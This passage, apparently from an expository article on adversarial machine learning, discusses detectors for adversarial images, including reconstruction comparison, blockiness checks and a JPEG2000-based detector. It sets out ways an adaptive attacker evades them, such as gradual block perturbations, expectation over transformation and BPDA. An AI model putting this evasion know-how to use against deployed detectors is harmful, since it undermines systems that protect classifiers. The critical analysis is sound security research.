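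Detection rates also vary with the attack and the dataset. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) lists detection rates for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 that range from 20.8% for the one-step attack to 98.1% for Carlini–Wagner. For the one-step attack on ImageNet, it lists 99.6%.

An attacker who knows about the comparison needs a perturbation that fools the classifier both before and after reconstruction. This rules out perturbations that reconstruction removes, such as the alternating pattern on the ramp, but not the block-constant perturbation. Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" if the average of the second block exceeds that of the first by more than 7. For the clean ramp, the difference is 8. Adding 0.6 to the first block and subtracting 0.6 from the second lowers it to 6.8 both before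 and after reconstruction, so the label is wrong but $d$ is zero.

### Measuring blockiness at known borders

A detector could also check the incoming picture for unusual brightness steps at block borders, which an attacker creates by shifting whole blocks. Averaging the signed steps along a border makes the shift easier to detect, because it changes every step by the same amount while the picture's texture partly cancels. If the steps along a 32-pixel border varied independently with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, their average would have a standard deviation of about 1.8. An attacker with a budget of 2/255 can move that average by 4 grey levels by shifting adjacent blocks in opposite directions.

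But an attacker can make the transition gradual. On the ramp, the attacker can subtract $\epsilon$ from the first six pixels, then $0.6\epsilon$ and $0.2\epsilon$ from the next two, and add the mirror image of this pattern to the second block. The step at the border then changes by $0.4\epsilon$, a fifth of the earlier $2\epsilon$, and the steps next to it change by the same amount. The block averages still move by $0.85\epsilon$ each, so the reconstructed jump grows by $1.7\epsilon$, which is 85% of the earlier increase.

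Detecting an attack by looking for seams after reconstruction is no easier, because clean images also have seams and the defender does not know how large they would have been without the attack. Reversing the signs of the perturbation even makes the reconstructed ramp less blocky than the clean one.

Clean pictures would also trigger false alarms. Many photographs have gone through JPEG compression, which leaves seams every eight pixels. In an uncropped picture, every border of a 32×32 grid coincides with one of these seams. The detector could compare the defender's borders with the JPEG seams between them, or the reconstruction could use a different block size. With ReconNet's 33×33 blocks, none of the borders inside a 256-pixel-wide picture coincide with JPEG seams. Cropping or resizing a picture after compression moves its JPEG seams and changes which borders coincide with them.

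Real edges are harder to rule out because a window frame or the side of a building can run exactly along a block border. In a 256-pixel-wide picture, a vertical edge at a random position has a 2.7% chance of falling on a border with 32×32 blocks, and a 12% chance with 8×8 blocks. A picture with many straight edges is therefore more likely to cause a false alarm. The detector can check whether the edge continues beyond the block or whether many borders shift together, but each extra condition also gives an attacker something to imitate or avoid.

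### A detector based on JPEG2000

Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas report detection rates between 97% and 100% for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Their title refers to compressive sensing, but they use JPEG2000 compression, so their results concern comparison before and after compression, not blockiness.

The detector uses two networks, an ordinary one and a copy retrained on compressed pictures. It adds random noise to the incoming picture to create a batch of variants, runs the batch through both networks, and compares the features just before the final layer with stored statistics for each class. This produces a list of distances for each network, one per class. The detector raises an alarm if the two lists differ by more than a threshold.

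Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas set the CIFAR-10 threshold at 5 so that all 10,000 clean test pictures passed with a margin, which is why those pictures raised no false alarms. Other pictures from the same collection would rarely exceed this threshold, but pictures from a different camera, or resized or heavily compressed ones, might. They also say they chose the threshold to give good results on adversarial pictures, which weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the attacks.

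The one-step attack, at the reported budget, left the ordinary network with 62.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, yet the detector flagged every attacked picture, including the majority that the network still classified correctly. The detector evidently responds to harmless perturbations, so it may also raise false alarms on sensor noise or ordinary processing, but the paper reports no such test.

They also report no attack on the detector, so the near-perfect detection rates apply only to attackers who do not try to avoid detection. An attacker could search for a perturbation that misleads both networks in the same way by penalising the difference between their lists of distances. Expectation over transformation could handle the random noise, and BPDA could handle a rank-based statistical test.

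### Detectors under adaptive attack

Earlier detectors performed poorly against attackers who took them into account. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cite the successful attacks in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper, subtitled "Bypassing Ten Detection Methods", as a sign of how difficult the problem is. They also argue that two detectors that use an additional network overfit to specific types of perturbation.

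*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) adapted a linear filter from early steganalysis, the branch of image forensics that searches for messages hidden in pictures. The filter reliably detected perturbations from projected gradient descent on MNIST for several settings of the attack. This gives some support for using a blockiness measure as a detector, since such a measure also looks for small statistical irregularities between pixels. But small changes are easier to detect in the large uniform areas of handwritten digits than in photographs, which have much more texture.

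More recent evidence comes from a related problem, detecting AI-generated pictures. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) attacked three reconstruction-based detectors with perturbations designed to make generated pictures pass as real. Compressing the attacked pictures with JPEG at quality 90 slightly improved detection because it damaged the perturbations. Stronger compression made the detectors less accurate in general, which outweighed this benefit. Even after compression or blurring, the detectors usually mistook the attacked pictures for real ones.
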